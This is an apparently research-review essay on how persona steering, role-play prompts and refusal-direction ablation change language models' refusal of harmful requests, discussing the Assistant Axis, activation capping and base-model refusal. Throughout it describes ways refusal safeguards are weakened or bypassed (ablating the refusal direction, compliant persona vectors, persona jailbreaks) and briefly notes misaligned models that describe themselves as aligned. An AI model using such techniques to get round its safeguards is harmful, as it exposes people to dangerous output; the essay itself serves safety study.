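The most striking figure in the table is Llama's return to 96.8 percent when Zhong and Li ablated the persona direction at layer 20. But they had added the vector at that same layer. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activity there, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ the persona direction scaled to length one, and $\beta$ the amount added. Adding it and then ablating it gives

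$$(\mathbf{h} + \beta\hat{\mathbf{v}}) - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{h} + \beta\hat{\mathbf{v}}) \;=\; \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}$$

The amount $\beta$ drops out, so the network continues as if it had not been steered and only its ordinary activity along the persona direction had been ablated. The recovery therefore can't show how the persona suppressed refusal, because none of the added persona was left. The random control has the opposite problem, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the persona vector and ablating it leaves almost all of the vector in place.

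Unsteered Llama refuses 97.4 percent of the time, and removing its own activity along the compliant direction at layer 20 lowers this only to 96.8 percent. Adding the vector can block refusal, but the default Assistant's refusals hardly depend on its normal position along this direction, at least at that layer. A gate of this kind may therefore exist but play little part in ordinary refusals.

Ablation at layer 22 is a less trivial test because two more layers have processed the persona vector. Refusal returned to 85.9 percent in Llama and rose slightly above its baseline in Qwen, so most of the vector's effect must come after layer 22. By layer 24, ablation restored only about half of Llama's refusals, presumably because the effect had spread into other directions.

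Zhong and Li also ablated the persona direction at layer 18, which barely changed refusal. They take the whole pattern as evidence that the effect belongs to a band of late layers. But they added the vector at layer 20, so ablation at layer 18 could not remove it, and its effect had to appear after layer 20.

### What happened when the refusal signal was added early

The harm scores make it hard to believe that the persona overrides a strong refusal signal, which is what the early addition seems to show. This apparent override makes the early addition the most important result for the expression gate. In Llama, Llama Guard 3 rated 98.1 percent of these responses unsafe. But the StrongREJECT classifier, which scores harm from 0 to 1, gave them an average of 0.008, lower than the 0.013 it gave the unsteered model's responses. GPT-4o rated how much usable harmful information each response contained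 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.01. Qwen's scores conflicted in the same way.

Llama's outputs were rarely recognisable refusals and hardly ever useful to someone with bad intentions. The model may have repeated the request or produced broken text on a dangerous topic, which one classifier could flag while the others did not. The 95.8 percent in the bypass column therefore depends almost entirely on Llama Guard.

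Llama refused 85.9 percent of the requests when the persona vector was added and then ablated at layer 22, but only 31.9 percent when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14. Adding the refusal direction was meant to strengthen refusal, yet it reduced refusal by 54 percentage points even with most of the persona's influence removed. The early addition evidently did something other than restore a normal signal, so its failure under the compliant persona is weak evidence about whether a gate exists. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell only from 75.7 to 69.3 percent.

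Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a failure of its own, so they base their main claim on ablating the persona direction. Because ablation at layer 20 is close to a tautology, the claim depends on ablation at layer 22.

Adding the refusal vector near the output brought refusal back only when the request was harmful. Zhong and Li tested 50 harmless questions, such as how a refrigerator works, with the persona and late refusal vectors both in place, and the models refused none of them. Consistent with the expression gate, the late vector seems to add to a signal that the model had already produced by recognizing harm, rather than simply forcing the model to write an apology.

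More than half of Llama's responses under the compliant persona alone were classed as "degenerate", the category for responses that fit no other. It also includes 25.9 percent of unsteered Qwen's responses, and both models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently while steered. Some of the degenerate responses may therefore be vague answers, changes of subject or harmless advice rather than nonsense. If many of them are, the persona vector removed the usual phrases of refusal without making the model willing to help, and the refusal rate of 1.6 percent understates how much unwillingness remained. Human readers could check this by sorting a few hundred of the responses.

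### Whether the compliant direction is a persona

The eight instructions for the opposite of compliance call for refusal as well as a guarded personality. One tells the model to treat every question as dangerous and to respond with "suspicion, refusal, and extensive disclaimers". Others tell it to withhold technical details or never to answer directly. The compliant instructions warn against refusals and evasions. Subtracting the average for one set from the average for the other therefore gives a vector that separates answering from refusing, though it may also contain other differences.

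Neither set of instructions mentions whether the character cares about people getting hurt. Steering along the compliant persona direction may therefore be the same as subtracting refusal. This circularity arises when researchers define a character by whether it refuses.

Zhong and Li reply with geometry. At layer 20, they compared the compliant direction, the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis, which they extracted using 88 traits:

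| Pair of directions | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

Cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045 in absolute value. If the persona vector were the refusal direction with its sign reversed, the cosine between them would be −1. Zhong and Li conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the effect.

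The cosine alone does not establish this, because a long enough persona vector can cancel much of the activity along the refusal direction even if it points only slightly against it. Moving the activity three units along the persona direction shifts it 0.54 units against refusal in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to stop a refusal depends on how far the activity normally extends along the refusal direction. The comparison between the models is better evidence for Zhong and Li, because Qwen's persona vector opposes refusal more directly than Llama's but suppressed it much less.

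Steering could also cancel a refusal direction that they didn't measure. The one they measured separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but their anti-compliant instructions produce evasive refusals of any question. Joad and colleagues found that different reasons for refusing give different directions, some almost perpendicular. To rule this out, one could build the compliant direction from instructions that never mention answering or refusing, or remove several known refusal directions from it before steering.

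Another difficulty is that the cosine with the Assistant Axis is slightly positive, so steering towards compliance moves the model a little closer to the default Assistant. By that measure, $c$ has hardly changed, and if anything it has risen. The experiment seems to have produced an Assistant with a different policy about answering, rather than the ruthless smuggler needed to test the readout account. The small negative cosine between refusal and the Assistant Axis doesn't count against the readout account either.

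These angles also depend heavily on how researchers construct the persona direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports cosines between the persona and refusal directions of +0.58 to +0.82 in two transformers, the standard type of network behind chat models, and of −0.49 to +0.02 in three models of other types.

### Steered and prompted personas

Even with a cleaner vector, steering may not put a model in the same state as asking it to play a character. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to give models the same personalities, based on the five traits of standard personality tests, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They then counted how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts.

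| Model | Unsafe responses, prompted personas | Unsafe responses, steered personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, and it is also the model in which Zhong and Li found their largest effect. That effect may partly reflect the model's general sensitivity to steering.

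With a system prompt describing a highly conscientious and agreeable character, Llama gave unsafe responses 3.8 percent of the time. Steering it towards the same personality, at a strength that made the personality equally noticeable in ordinary conversation, raised the rate to 81.8 percent, the highest of any steered persona. A diligent, agreeable character's willingness to do whatever people ask would not easily explain this difference, because the prompt should then have had a similar effect. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama's conscientiousness vector happens to point away from refusal.

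They also compared activations directly. Two ways of prompting a persona produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 in the layers they considered most relevant to safety. Steered and prompted personas had cosine similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. Steering with a persona vector can change a model's behavior without reproducing the internal state behind that persona, so the effects of steering are weak evidence about the effects of character.

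Prompted personas behaved more as one would expect characters to. Low conscientiousness was among the most dangerous single traits in all four models, and the personas ranked similarly across models.

### Who the model takes the user to be

Information about identity can also affect refusal earlier in the network. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied the user's character instead of the model's. They built directions in Llama 2 13B for altruistic, selfish and law-abiding users, among others, then tested the model on 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound less suspicious.

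Without steering, the model responded to 39 percent of the prompts. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised this to 52 percent. Subtracting a direction for refusal raised it only to about 42 percent, though that direction came from yes-or-no questions about whether to respond and was probably cruder than the one Arditi and colleagues used. Steering worked best at layer 13 of 40, about a third of the way through the network, while Zhong and Li intervened almost two-thirds of the way through Llama.

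To see what had changed, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the model's activations from a request into a second prompt, which asked the model to explain the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish direction, the explanations became charitable. The model attributed a request for misinformation about a current event to interest in a "fictional study" meant to make readers think, and a question about selling imitations of popular brands to a wish to avoid plagiarism.

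In the toy model, this lowers $h$, the recognised harm, before the refusal signal forms, so every account predicts fewer refusals. The result doesn't support the readout account, because the Assistant's character may have stayed the same throughout. But it does show that information about a person can enter before the refusal signal forms, so Zhong and Li's picture, which places content before the signal and identity after it, is too simple.

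The evidence for this route has its own gap because the copied activity included the steering vector. A vector for an unselfish user could therefore make the explanation kinder even if a kinder interpretation didn't cause the response. The people who checked the automatic scoring also agreed only moderately with one another.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a small component to extract what the model believes about its user from an ordinary conversation and to write an altered belief back in. Changing the model's belief about the user's intent from hostile to benign lowered refusal on StrongREJECT from 98 to 62 percent. Changing its belief about the user's gender lowered refusal to 87 percent, as did random changes of the same size. About 25 percentage points of the drop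 therefore seem specific to intent.

The model's belief about the user may not be separate from its recognition of harm. Holmov and colleagues took many of their examples of hostile users from a collection of adversarial prompts, so a direction that separates hostile from benign users may also separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* also reports that internal representations of the user predict refusal, and that each kind of user attribute occupies several dimensions.

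Information about the user can also make models more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models tended to refuse harmful tasks more often when given a short biography of the user, especially one that disclosed a mental health condition.

### What persona prompts do to refusal rates

Most studies of persona and refusal simply tell a model to adopt a character and count its refusals. Models usually refuse less in an assigned character than as the default Assistant, but the size of the drop varies greatly between models. *PersonaHate* (2026) compared direct requests for hateful text with requests made through a persona. With a persona, the refusal rate fell from 96.2 to 29.5 percent in GPT-4o-mini, from 100 to 79.9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100 to 87.7 percent in Claude 3 Haiku. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025)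 found that personas mostly lowered refusal in Qwen and Ernie and had weaker effects in Hunyuan.

The values of an assigned character do not always explain why a model refuses less. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups, a task from social psychology. The model refused 23.8 percent of the time when the prompt named the study and used the original groups. Adding one sentence describing an agreeable character reduced this to 2.5 percent, and describing a sceptical, independent character instead reduced it to 1.9 percent. Opposite personalities had almost the same effect, so having any assigned identity may have mattered more than which identity it was. The added sentence might also have signalled that the task was only a simulation. Bose points out that testing a bare name with no personality would help to separate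 these explanations.

Personas can also increase refusal of harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and asked them to classify texts. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4 percent of the time, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1 percent of the time. Some Gemma 2 models, however, refused more than their predecessors. Overall, the task and model mattered more than the persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects.

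A persona can fade over a long conversation even when its instructions stay the same. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. At first, the characters answered more harmful questions than the default Assistant and refused more harmless ones. As the models drifted out of character, they refused harmful questions more often, moving back towards the default Assistant's rate.

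Some of the unnecessary refusals were in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, a model playing Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, objected that she was not some Disney character's personal assistant. The default model explained where Minnie lives in the cartoons.

This pattern is hard to explain with a harm gate that ignores character. It fits both the readout account and the expression gate, since both predict that refusal returns as the Assistant does. Telling these two accounts apart requires a measurement inside the network. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports one, with results much like those of Chua and colleagues. Under role-play prompts, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. This fits the readout account,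 with the same caveat about the wording of the prompts.

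## Moving a model towards the Assistant persona reduces harm mostly without refusals

Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, pushed three models back towards their default Assistant persona. Harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models, even though models usually refuse less when they play an assigned character. Most of the time, the model went on discussing the subject and gave a harmless answer.

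The toy model cannot represent this result, because it allows only answering and refusing. If steering restores the Assistant ($c = 1$) and the request is harmful ($h = 1$), both the readout rule and the expression gate predict a refusal.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and used a language model to write five instructions for each. The models answered questions in every role, and a language model checked how fully each answer played the part. Averaging a model's activity over its answers in a role gives a role vector $\mathbf{r}_j$. Averaging over its answers as the default Assistant gives $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{Assistant}}$. The axis is the difference between the default Assistant and the average of the $N$ role vectors:

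$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{r}_j$$

The team also found that the direction along which the role vectors differ most is similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Evaluators, consultants and analysts lie at the Assistant end, and ghosts, hermits and bohemians at the other. But this direction leaves out much of what distinguishes the roles. It takes four dimensions in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama to capture 70 percent of the variation between them.

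The definition of the axis doesn't involve refusal, so the axis is a reasonable candidate for the independent measure of character needed to test the readout account fairly. A few of the roles, such as the demon, are wicked, but others, such as the bard and the hermit, differ from the Assistant in ways that have little to do with harm.

Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it named its developer, Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the models write in mystical, theatrical prose.

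### Harmful answers under persona prompts

For the main safety test, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts from an existing dataset covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt pairs a question with an instruction to adopt a persona likely to go along with it, such as a cyberbully or a conspiracy theorist. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6 percent of a sample of 200.

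Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time with the persona instruction, depending on the model, and 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time with the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant at a middle layer substantially reduced harmful answers under the persona instruction.

In one example, a user asked Llama, which had been instructed to be a violent eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. The unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Because the steered model still answered the question, a test that counts stock refusal phrases would have recorded compliance.

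A little arithmetic shows why refusal rates miss this kind of change. Let $\rho$ be the share of replies that are refusals and $q$ the share of the remaining replies that are harmful. The overall share of harmful replies is then

$$H = (1 - \rho)\,q$$

Suppose that steering raises $\rho$ from 0.10 to 0.15 while $H$ falls from 0.80 to 0.30. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lu and colleagues describe. Then $q$ must have dropped from 0.89 to 0.35. If $q$ had stayed at 0.89, the extra refusals would have lowered $H$ only to 0.76. So nearly all of the improvement comes from changes in what the model writes when it doesn't refuse.

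Some of these harmless replies required no restraint. In another example, the persona was a business owner who evades taxes, and the question was how to reduce overhead costs. Unsteered Qwen recommended shell companies in tax havens, while the steered version recommended negotiating with suppliers. That question is harmless without the persona, so every account predicts an ordinary answer once steering has weakened the persona. The same is true of a question about coping with difficult exams, which the dataset puts to a habitual cheat. Sorting the 1,100 questions by whether they are harmful on their own would show how much of the effect comes from questions like these.

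Other replies seem to misunderstand the question. Steered Qwen, playing a hacker who wants to avoid detection on other people's systems, recommended strong passwords and regular software updates. When it played a human trafficker and was asked about choosing victims, it gave bland advice on recruiting staff. Someone who objected to trafficking would probably have said so. Steering may have weakened both the persona and the model's understanding of what the user wanted. If so, the answer is harmless but expresses no disapproval.

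### Where a refusal ends

Whether a redirection counts as a refusal also depends on the scoring. Lu and colleagues gave their judge separate categories for refusals and for replies that stay on the topic without providing usable harmful information. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses a judge instructed to count redirection to legal alternatives as a refusal. By that standard, steered Llama's advice about boycotts could well be a refusal, and the finding that refusals barely rose might not hold.

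The distinction between refusing and quietly redirecting still matters for the refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues selected that direction by its effect on the model's tendency to refuse. Experiments would have to test whether it also controls quiet redirection.

A small experiment suggests that a model can lose much of its refusal language and still withhold information. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma 2 9B for information it declines to reveal, such as its system prompt, and then suppressed the internal features that were most active on such questions. Measured by refusal phrases, the refusal rate fell from 100 to 35 percent. But when a language model classified the answers, formal refusals had fallen only from 65 to 40 percent, while deflections had risen from 35 to 50 percent. Gemma disclosed little more than before.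 With at most 20 prompts in each category, the percentages are imprecise, and declining to discuss oneself is different from declining to cause harm.

The same model still refused these questions when a direction built the way Arditi and colleagues built theirs was added, but it gave different reasons. Words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred, while random directions of the same size produced no such rise. The direction therefore affects the reasons a model gives for refusing as well as whether it refuses.

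### Activation capping

Constant steering risks damaging a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a lighter intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. With $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ for the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ for a threshold, it changes the activity $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\,\min\!\big(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

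If $\tau = 5$ and the activity extends 3 units along the axis, the minimum is $-2$, so the formula adds 2 units and brings the activity up to 5. If the activity extends 7 units, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap sets a floor on how Assistant-like the activity is.

The team set the threshold at the 25th percentile of a large sample of ordinary and role-playing answers, which is close to the default Assistant's average. They applied it at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. The true reduction may be somewhat smaller than either figure,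 because the team chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on prompts from the same dataset.

Capping also changed conversations in which there was no harmful request to refuse. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had awakened Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user a pioneer. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a distressed user withdrew from other people. Llama went along with this when uncapped, but suggested contact with others when capped. A flat refusal would have been a poor response in both conversations, and the Assistant did less harm by answering differently.

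These are individual conversations, and the team checked its chosen settings against them, so they illustrate the effect better than they measure its size.

### Distance from the Assistant and later conduct

Steering and capping change the model's position on the axis directly. Lu and colleagues also varied it using only prompts. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, recorded where each answer lay on the axis, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. They measured the position before asking the harmful question, so a refusal of that question could not have affected it.

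The farther the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the next one was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Position therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in harmful answers (the squared correlations are 0.15 to 0.27). Answers near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful ones, while answers far from it did so only in some roles.

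An angel and a demon, for instance, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The team interprets this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful conduct possible, but whether it happens depends on the new character. The toy model's $c$ therefore combines whether the network is playing the Assistant with whether the character it is playing cares about harm, although the two can vary separately. A network playing an angel is not playing the Assistant, but its character still cares about harm.

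### Staying in role or having values

A sceptic could say that the axis measures only how firmly the model stays in its usual role. The way it is built supports this reading, because it contrasts the Assistant with all other personas, good or bad. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction just as a scale from the Assistant to other personas, and builds it from neutral prompts that would suit an assistant or a talking dog equally well. On this view, steering towards the Assistant counteracts a persona prompt by making the model ignore the instruction to be someone else. The harmlessness then comes from whatever character the Assistant happens to have, and the axis itself does not represent concern for anyone.

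A model can also identify as a well-behaved assistant and still behave badly. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. These results concern how the models describe themselves, not where they lie on the Assistant Axis, but a harmful model that identifies as aligned could plausibly sit near the Assistant end.

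One capped conversation fits the sceptic's reading less well. The first message told Qwen to be a broker of inside information for illegal trading. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. If capping worked only by restoring the model's usual identity, Qwen should have dropped the role, so some of the Assistant's conduct evidently came back without all of its identity. The axis also promotes helpful human characters in models without post-training, so it represents more than being an AI.

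The axis probably measures closeness to one particular character, whose concern for others comes along with its manner and its job. Steering along it is enough to show that changing the character changes how much harm the model does, but not which trait is responsible. To find out, researchers could compare steering towards the Assistant with steering towards an angel, who shares the Assistant's concern for others but not its job.

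### What happens to the refusal direction

If the Assistant's character makes replies harmless by changing their content, without refusing, then the refusal direction is not its only output. This is consistent with the readout account, which requires the direction to carry the result of the Assistant's evaluation but allows other things to carry it too. Removing the refusal direction from a model therefore does not necessarily remove everything its character contributed to safety.

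The ablation experiments are some evidence against this conclusion. If the default Assistant had a strong habit of redirecting, it should still redirect when it can no longer refuse. Yet only 15 percent of the ablated Llama-3 8B's answers to harmful requests counted as safe in the 2024 experiment. Perhaps redirection also depends on the refusal direction, and a weak signal produces a change of subject while a strong one produces an apology. Or perhaps steering pushes a model further towards the Assistant than it normally is. The prompts could also explain the difference, because the 2024 experiment used harmful requests without any persona. But Llama-2's default system prompt still reduced harmful answers after ablation, which suggests that at least some of the Assistant's influence can work without the refusal direction.

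Lu and colleagues did not track the refusal direction while they moved the models along the axis, so their results can't decide between the readout account and the expression gate. The angle between the two directions doesn't help much either, since Zhong and Li found them nearly perpendicular in two smaller models. The missing experiment would use questions that are harmful even without the persona, and record the refusal signal at the decision token under a persona prompt, with and without steering towards the Assistant. If the signal rose as steering restored the Assistant persona, that would favour the readout account.

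Like adding Zhong and Li's persona vector, steering at a middle layer may come too late to change the refusal signal. Capping in the last third of the network very probably comes too late. If the readout account is right, this could explain why so few refusals returned, because the persona had already kept the signal low. The expression gate account has more difficulty explaining this result, because a signal that was present but not expressed should have produced refusals once the Assistant was restored. This is slight evidence for the readout account, and it would be stronger if fewer of the questions were harmless without their personas.

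Steering earlier in the network would test this explanation, as would holding the refusal signal at zero and checking whether the redirections persist. If they do, they are a separate output of the Assistant's character.

### Training models to give safe answers

Developers can also train for harmless replies that are not refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did so for GPT-5. Its earlier training had taught models to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The new method scores the reply itself, with helpfulness and safety each between 0 and 1:

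$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous details but offers general guidance might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The training still teaches the model to decline when a user clearly intends harm, preferably with a reason and a safe alternative.

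In a controlled comparison on safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, this training left safety about the same on malicious requests and improved it on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a flat refusal scores 1. A model can therefore become safer and more useful while giving fewer flat refusals, so a falling refusal rate doesn't by itself indicate weaker values.

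But the same result makes redirection weaker evidence of character. A model might offer boycotts instead of sabotage because the Assistant cares about people, or because training rewarded that kind of reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to make a model's reply more constructive while keeping its decision to refuse, so developers can adjust the form of a safe reply separately from the decision to refuse.

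Safe-completion training might also alter the refusal direction. Labunets traced the direction's narrowness in a small model to refusals that open with the same few words. If that explanation also holds for other models, those that learn many ways to withhold harmful details should have a less concentrated direction, and ablating a single vector should remove less of their caution.

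## Refusal before and outside the Assistant persona

If refusal expresses the Assistant's judgment, it should be weaker when the network writes text that isn't the Assistant's, and there should be little of it before developers train the Assistant. The toy model has $c = 0$ in both situations, so the readout rule gives $r = 0$ however harmful the content is. A harm gate doesn't depend on the Assistant, so it should react to a dangerous passage in a manual much as it reacts to a dangerous request.

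### Text without an Assistant

Outside a dialogue, a post-trained model mostly writes like a base model, a network that has only been pre-trained. In *The persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model treated the sentence as part of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the file's technical settings instead of writing a poem.

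Very dangerous text is an exception. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in it. The model changed the subject immediately every time. Developers may have removed such documents from the pre-training data, and Marks and colleagues don't report how the base model continued this one. But a model that lacked the knowledge would more likely have made up a wrong next step than changed the subject.

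In the second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 completes the user's turn of a conversation. The user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means working out a dice probability, one of Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The text stops just before the user announces the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

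To check that the wording hadn't caused this result, Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped the sides of the coin, which gave 50 versions. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 percent, so the bias came from post-training.

The coin flip is the less direct test of what happens outside the persona. An Assistant is about to reply to the user, so the network may already represent that character while it writes the user's words. The coin flip also involves no refusal. The document has no Assistant waiting to speak, but changing the subject isn't quite a refusal. Neither experiment measured activity along the refusal direction.

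### A filter, a leak or the network's own preferences

Post-training may have added a content filter to everything the network writes, whoever is speaking. This kind of harm gate would easily explain the document, but it explains the coin less easily. "Heads" and "tails" are both harmless words, and the poisoning task is in the prompt whichever way the coin lands, so a detector that only registered harm in the prompt would not be expected to favour one side. The filter could explain the coin only if it also predicted what the Assistant would be asked to write next.

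Another possibility is what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in all the text the network produces, perhaps in every character it plays. This would explain both experiments. But the Assistant's eagerness to help did not spread in the case of the request for a cat poem. If aversion to harm is the only trait that spreads, persona leakage is hard to distinguish from a filter.

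The network might also have acquired its own preferences, mirroring the Assistant's, as the shoggoth view suggests. We would then expect signs of them in many kinds of text, but Marks and colleagues usually see none outside chats, which they count as evidence against strong versions of the view. They also consider that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. This fits the coin flip fairly well, since no character in the story decides how a coin lands.

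They don't think their observations settle the matter. A useful variation would replace the poisoning task with a harmless one that the Assistant dislikes, such as a very tedious chore. The tilt should disappear if a harm filter causes it, and remain if one of the other explanations is right.

Another test would use moments when the model stops writing as the Assistant during the Assistant's turn. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder "{prompt}", the model continued what looked like a Python script. If a model still steered away from harmful text during such a lapse, neither occupying the Assistant's place in the template nor speaking in the Assistant's voice would be what matters.

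### Refusal in base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although researchers once commonly assumed that refusal develops only in post-training. Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested three base models in *Base LLMs refuse too*. The models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests.

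These base models refused while continuing transcripts in which a user makes a request and an assistant replies. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers even changed the template's usual label "model" to "assistant". A network trained on a lot of text about assistants can predict that one will turn down a request for a bomb, so these refusals are less of a problem for the readout account than they first appear.

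A test reported in the comments on *base llms refuse too* supports this. Pythia 12B, a base model whose training data is public, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, although many of the refusals were clumsy. The description evidently increased refusals, though perhaps by making the text resemble chatbot transcripts. Another commenter guessed that a base model would write a "henchman" with fewer scruples than an "assistant". Running the same requests with that label would be an easy way to test the readout account.

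The pre-training data of two of the three base models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, may also include ChatGPT's refusals, since both models date from after its release. LLaMA 1 7B predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences. Kissane and colleagues could not suppress these refusals by ablating a direction. Steering LLaMA 1 along its own base-model direction often produced what they call "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it does not understand or cannot help. One commenter suggests this is because such replies are very common on the internet.

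In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, by contrast, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, where adding it induced refusals and ablating it removed them. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had reinforced a mechanism the base model already had.

Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tried the transfer the other way round, taking directions from earlier or separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B and applying them to the Instruct version, the chat model that Meta released:

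| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct version itself | 1% | 100% |
| A separately fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct version. In the separately fine-tuned version, adding it made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless prompts, but ablating it changed nothing. The base model's direction for whether a statement is true transferred well to the Instruct version. A classifier built on it was about as accurate there as one built on the Instruct version's own truth direction.

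Du and colleagues also found poor transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, the same families in which Kissane and colleagues had found good transfer from chat to base. Both results can be right if the chat model's direction includes what the base model relies on plus something more. Ablating the chat model's direction would then stop refusals in the base model, while ablating the base model's direction would leave the chat model enough to keep refusing.

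### A weak precursor in OLMo-3

OLMo-3's developer released copies of the model from many stages of training, so researchers can compare it before and after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson built a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model and compared it with the refusal direction after post-training. The cosine between them was 0.155, while random directions with the same spread as the model's activity mostly stayed below 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

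Noisy measurement probably doesn't explain the low figure. When Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts in half, both halves gave nearly the same directions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that refusal directions in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models mostly keep a cosine above 0.9 when the prompts are resampled. Over 13 late pre-training checkpoints, the precursor in OLMo-3 settled into its own final form without moving much closer to the eventual refusal direction. The cosine between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

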